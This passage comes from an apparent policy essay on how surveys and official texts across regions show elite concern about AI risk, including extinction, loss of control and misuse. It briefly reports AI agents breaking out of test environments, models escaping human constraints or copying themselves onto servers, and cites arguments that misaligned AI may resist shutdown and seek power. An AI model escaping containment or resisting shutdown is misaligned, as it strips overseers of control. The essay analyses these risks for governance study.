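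The sample is also too uneven to compare officials by region. Europe supplied 37 percent of respondents and Sub-Saharan Africa 5.6 percent, or about 73 people. About 130 respondents worked in government. If they were spread across regions in the same proportions as the whole sample, only about seven were from Sub-Saharan Africa.

A second survey in the same report covers far more countries. From March to June 2025, more than 11,000 business executives in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. AI ranked among the top five risks in 20 economies, including the United States, where it came fourth. The table shows the results for five regions.

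| Region | Economies surveyed | AI in the top five | Where, and at what rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf monarchies | 6 | 4 | Kuwait (1st), Saudi Arabia (2nd), Oman and the United Arab Emirates (3rd) |
| Southeast Asia | 8 | 5 | Vietnam (1st), Indonesia (3rd), Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand (4th) |
| European Union | 25 | 3 | Germany (1st), Belgium and Romania (5th) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 3 | Ghana (2nd), Rwanda (3rd), Kenya (5th) |
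| Latin America | 17 | 0 | None |

AI did not make the top five in Britain or India, and the results do not include mainland China. The European Union and Sub-Saharan Africa had the same share of economies with AI in the top five, which doesn't fit the idea that AI is mainly a concern in rich countries.

A low rank for AI may only mean that executives consider other problems worse. In Ecuador, for example, they chose crime, unemployment, poor public services, recession and debt. Each economy had only about 95 respondents on average, so a few answers could move AI into or out of the top five. Executives in Ghana, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines ranked unemployment first, and some may have chosen AI because they expected it to replace workers.

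In the *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) from the French insurer AXA, AI and big data overtook climate change as experts' top risk. The report covers 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions, 89 percent of whom come from AXA itself, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?*. Each expert ranked five of 20 risks by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. AXA had changed both its panel and its list of risks since 2025, so part of AI's rise from fourth place may not reflect a change in opinion.

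Most of AXA's experts seem to have been worried about something other than extinction. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that, of those who selected AI, 34 percent gave human rights, bias and the misuse of data as their reason for concern, and 28 percent gave jobs. The third most common reason was that nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its decisions.

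Regional rankings differed somewhat. European experts ranked geopolitical instability first, climate change second and AI third. In Morocco, 129 experts ranked cyber risks first and AI second, according to iAfrica's *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI*. These differences are small compared with AI's rise in the rankings worldwide. Allianz (2026), another insurer, found that AI rose from tenth to second place among business risks in a single year and moved up strongly in every region.

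No one appears to have surveyed policy elites in several regions for their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. The World Economic Forum could come close to doing this by adding one question with a clear outcome and deadline, though it would have to recruit many more officials outside Europe and North America.

### Why official texts are weaker evidence

Someone who answers an anonymous survey has little to gain by hiding their opinion. Officials write public documents to reassure voters, attract investment, pressure rivals or satisfy a coalition partner, and many people have to approve the wording.

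At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The signatories came from every inhabited continent and included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. Negotiators probably found wording that each government could accept for its own reasons, whether it feared deepfakes in an election or rogue AI, so the declaration is weak evidence that these governments agreed about the danger.

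When a ministry's strategy doesn't mention extinction, the omission is as hard to interpret as when a legislator has never mentioned it publicly. The ministry may also have left it out to avoid frightening people.

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, rather than only for machines far beyond human ability, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term too. Anyone who counts mentions of superintelligence in US government documents will therefore find a sudden surge that reflects only a change of vocabulary.

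### What four governments say about survival, control, misuse and competition

Among recent official texts from the United States, China, the European Union and Britain, a Chinese one is the most explicit about human survival. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

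Party officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas the leadership endorses, so the essay carries more weight than a professor's newspaper column. But the essay describes this only as a possibility and gives no estimate of how likely it is.

The White House accord does not include extinction among the risks it lists. In Europe, the best-known official references to extinction, by Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, are from 2023.

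Official texts from all four mention loss of control, although they mean different things by it. The accord asks companies to monitor whether their models are aligned and to ensure that the models don't hack into other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This is a direct response to incidents like those of summer 2026. The Qiushi essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. An official Chinese safety framework had already mentioned in 2024 that AI might one day copy itself and try to take control from humans.

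Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the public accounts of their talks don't quite match. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Such an agreement would also cover only part of the problem, because keeping an officer involved in every decision to launch a missile would not stop a civilian system from copying itself onto rented servers.

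The European Union is the only one of the four with binding, bloc-wide rules on the control of general-purpose models. The code of practice that accompanies its AI Act lists four main systemic risks: loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on August 2 to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

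The first major test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such testing because the law exempts research. The dispute is about whether companies can contain their current systems, so a Commission lawyer could pursue it vigorously even if they thought the idea of extinction was absurd.

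Governments agree more about misuse. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and China's 2024 framework also warned that AI could spread knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized its work on weapons, cyberattacks and other crime. Governments already have police forces and intelligence agencies to deal with people who misuse technology, which may be why officials find misuse easier to discuss than a machine with its own goals.

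Competition is most prominent in American documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security states that a June executive order would ensure the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation". It also highlights agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on the military's classified networks. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted US exports, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Other governments are competing too. China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Britain and the European Union published plans in 2025 to build up their own AI industries.

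### Is extinction a concern for rich countries?

Many governments outside this group have urgent reasons to think about AI that are unrelated to extinction. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact*, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, calls for judging AI by its impact on people's lives. The institute writes that hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries still lack reliable access to healthcare, education and other essential services. It sees using AI well as the best opportunity for these countries, much more than competing to build the most advanced models.

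AI's present harms are also serious in countries with small budgets to address them. Goldstuck (2026) writes from South Africa in *AI climbs the WEF risk ladder as trust erodes* that criminals can attack a small business in Johannesburg or Nairobi with the same ransomware methods they use against multinationals. Deepfakes can reach a local African election through the same platforms as elsewhere.

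These priorities support an argument against spending officials' time on extinction risk. Suppose a government has four people who understand AI. If two of them spend a year preparing for a conference on superintelligence, they can't spend that year protecting hospitals from ransomware. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test this argument, because they measured readers' concern, not how a small ministry divides its time.

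In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that Global South countries should prepare for much more advanced systems. They define highly capable AI as AI that performs economically valuable work at least as well as humans, and they expected it within five to ten years. Their "Global South" covers more than 130 countries and excludes China and Singapore.

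Many poorer countries have grown by offering cheap labor, first in factories and more recently in call centers and other online services. If AI does this work for even less, foreign companies will move it back to their own countries, and these poorer countries will lose their main advantage in world trade. They could also suffer more from AI-enabled warfare, since many already have recurring armed conflicts. In 2017, Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups.

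Weak courts and regulators make it harder to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens. Abungu and colleagues cite surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. People who trust technology more may be easier for AI to manipulate. Systems trained mostly on Western data could displace local cultures, and adapting a model to local data may not change the model's underlying values.

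Abungu and colleagues' final reason is that misaligned AI could cause mass death, possibly including human extinction. Like Carlsmith, they argue that systems with badly specified goals may resist shutdown and seek power. They add that such deaths would be particularly unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. They also note that many ethnic communities in these countries have traditions of caring for people not yet born, so concern for distant generations is not foreign there.

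The other five reasons considerably weaken the objection about officials' time. A team studying how advanced AI could affect call centers, elections and police surveillance would be working on some of its country's most urgent problems, and could also consider loss of control. The objection is stronger against work on extinction alone, since Kenya's government can't prevent a catastrophe that starts in a data center in Texas.

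Abungu and colleagues partly concede this. They think domestic rules would have limited effect because people could use a virtual private network to get around a national block on an AI system. They recommend that countries form coalitions and pressure Western governments and AI companies while the technology is still under development. The least certain part of their case is whether such coalitions would have much influence. An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), discussed the role of these countries in governing catastrophic AI risk.

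Poorer countries also have different interests. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes large differences among them, while many depend on a few foreign countries and companies for computing power, capital and models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that an earlier technology partnership between India and African countries had moderate results, and expects poor coordination and unclear responsibilities to matter even more with AI. CSIS's *An Open Door* explains that many of these countries increasingly face a choice between American and Chinese partners. A government that needs chips from either country will hesitate to demand that its supplier slow down AI development.

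All of this evidence is about what these countries might gain or lose, and none of it measures how likely a Nigerian minister or a Brazilian senator thinks extinction is.

### Does it matter where the developers are?

Proximity to AI developers doesn't explain the executives' rankings well. If it made elites more worried, concern should be highest in the countries that build the most advanced models. AI came fourth in the United States, but it wasn't in the top five in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and it came first in Kuwait and Vietnam, neither of which builds frontier models. If proximity instead made elites less worried, perhaps because they profit from AI, the American ranking would be the hard one to explain.

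Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, but of the two, only China has recently published an official essay that raises human survival so directly. Hosting developers evidently doesn't lead governments to talk about the risk in the same way. However, two countries are far too few to test this, and one essay may not represent what Chinese officials think.

Location matters more for what a government can do. All six companies that signed the accord are American, and Trump could invite their leaders to the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting without signing, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. On December 3, Reuters reported that the signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside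 auditors by the end of the month. The European Union has less personal influence over these companies, but it can threaten to keep them out of a market of roughly 450 million people. A small country has neither that kind of influence nor a market that large.

### Rivalry and fear of falling behind

Rivalry can make governments with identical beliefs behave differently. Suppose the American, Chinese and Kenyan governments all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4 percent if the United States and China race, 3 percent if one of them slows down alone, and 1 percent if both do. If either rival slowed down alone, it would reduce the risk by only one percentage point and give the other the lead. Both might therefore race while calling for an agreement. Kenya has no lead to protect, so it could loudly demand that both slow down. Someone comparing the three governments' speeches might wrongly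 conclude that Kenya's officials were the most worried.

This describes American policy fairly well. The US government rejected global governance in February and stressed leadership in June, but by November Trump was discussing guardrails with Xi. Many elites expect the rivalry to last. In the World Economic Forum survey, 68 percent of respondents expected a multipolar or fragmented world order in ten years, and only 6 percent expected a revival of the US-led order.

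Rivalry can also give a government a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a country whose companies are behind would benefit if the leading companies slowed down. Qiushi's warning might therefore be less sincere than it looks. But Chinese companies were already behind in 2023, so this motive can't easily explain why the strongest language appeared in November 2026, a few months after AI agents escaped in the United States. Real alarm at those incidents or preparation for the summit in Shenzhen would explain the timing better.

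### Regulatory tradition

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so European regulation of AI can't have begun as a response to the alarm about extinction in 2023. The proposal followed the EU's usual approach to product safety, which sets stricter rules for products that could do more harm. The alarm in 2023 may have had more influence on the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added during the negotiations.

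Britain shows how weak the link between alarm and regulation can be. In 2023, its government did more than almost any other to put extreme AI risks on the international agenda, yet that same year it chose to leave AI to existing regulators instead of passing a general law. Officials in Brussels would seem far more worried than those in London if we judged them by their laws, but the order would reverse if we judged them by their speeches.

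European experts have little confidence in their governments despite strict rules. Of the AXA experts who selected AI as a major risk, only 3 percent in Europe thought the authorities were well prepared for it, compared with 9 percent worldwide. The worldwide figure was 7 percent in 2023 and 11 percent in 2025, according to L'ADN, so it has hardly changed since the AI Act became law. Perhaps Europeans expect more from their governments, or know more about how slowly the rules are taking effect.

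### Trust in technology and the state

Surveys show large regional differences in public trust. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. In Brazil, trust in AI was much higher than understanding of it. Other surveys they cite found more optimism about AI in developing countries generally, and falling trust in technology in the United States and Britain.

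Public trust explains at best a small part of how elites rank AI. Elites grow up in the same societies as the public, so they might share its attitudes. Executives in Brazil, India and South Africa fit this explanation because they left AI out of their top five, while American executives included it. But British executives also left it out, even though trust had fallen in Britain. Executives in Ghana, Rwanda, Indonesia and Vietnam don't fit either, because they ranked AI in the top three.

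People can also trust the technology without trusting the state, or the reverse. Someone who believes her government would step in before anything went badly wrong might put extinction below 1 percent even if she considered AI extremely dangerous. Such confidence may vary with age. In AXA's survey of 24,000 members of the public, among those who selected AI as a major risk, 37 percent of people under 35 thought the authorities were prepared for it, compared with 21 percent of those aged 55 and over. Senior officials mostly belong to the older group, but they also know more about their government's preparations than other people their age.

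### Access to evaluation results

Officials who can examine dangerous models directly may reach different conclusions from those who have to rely on news reports. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models. By contrast, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society by the end of 2024. They attributed this to a shortage of money and expertise and to many other priorities.

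Access varies within countries too. In September 2026, a coalition of organizations urged the White House to publish its framework for reviewing the most advanced models, arguing that lawmakers needed full access to it while they worked on their own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A member of Congress may therefore know little more about these reviews than a member of parliament in Ghana. The accord requires an outside evaluator to check each company's safeguards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so the results might be hard to compare even if the companies published everything.

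Nobody knows whether better access would raise or lower officials' estimates, but the European Commission's new powers make it possible to study this. Researchers could survey the Commission's AI staff anonymously before and after they evaluate their first models, and ask officials in countries without such access the same questions. Comparing the answers could show how much the evidence itself changes people's minds.
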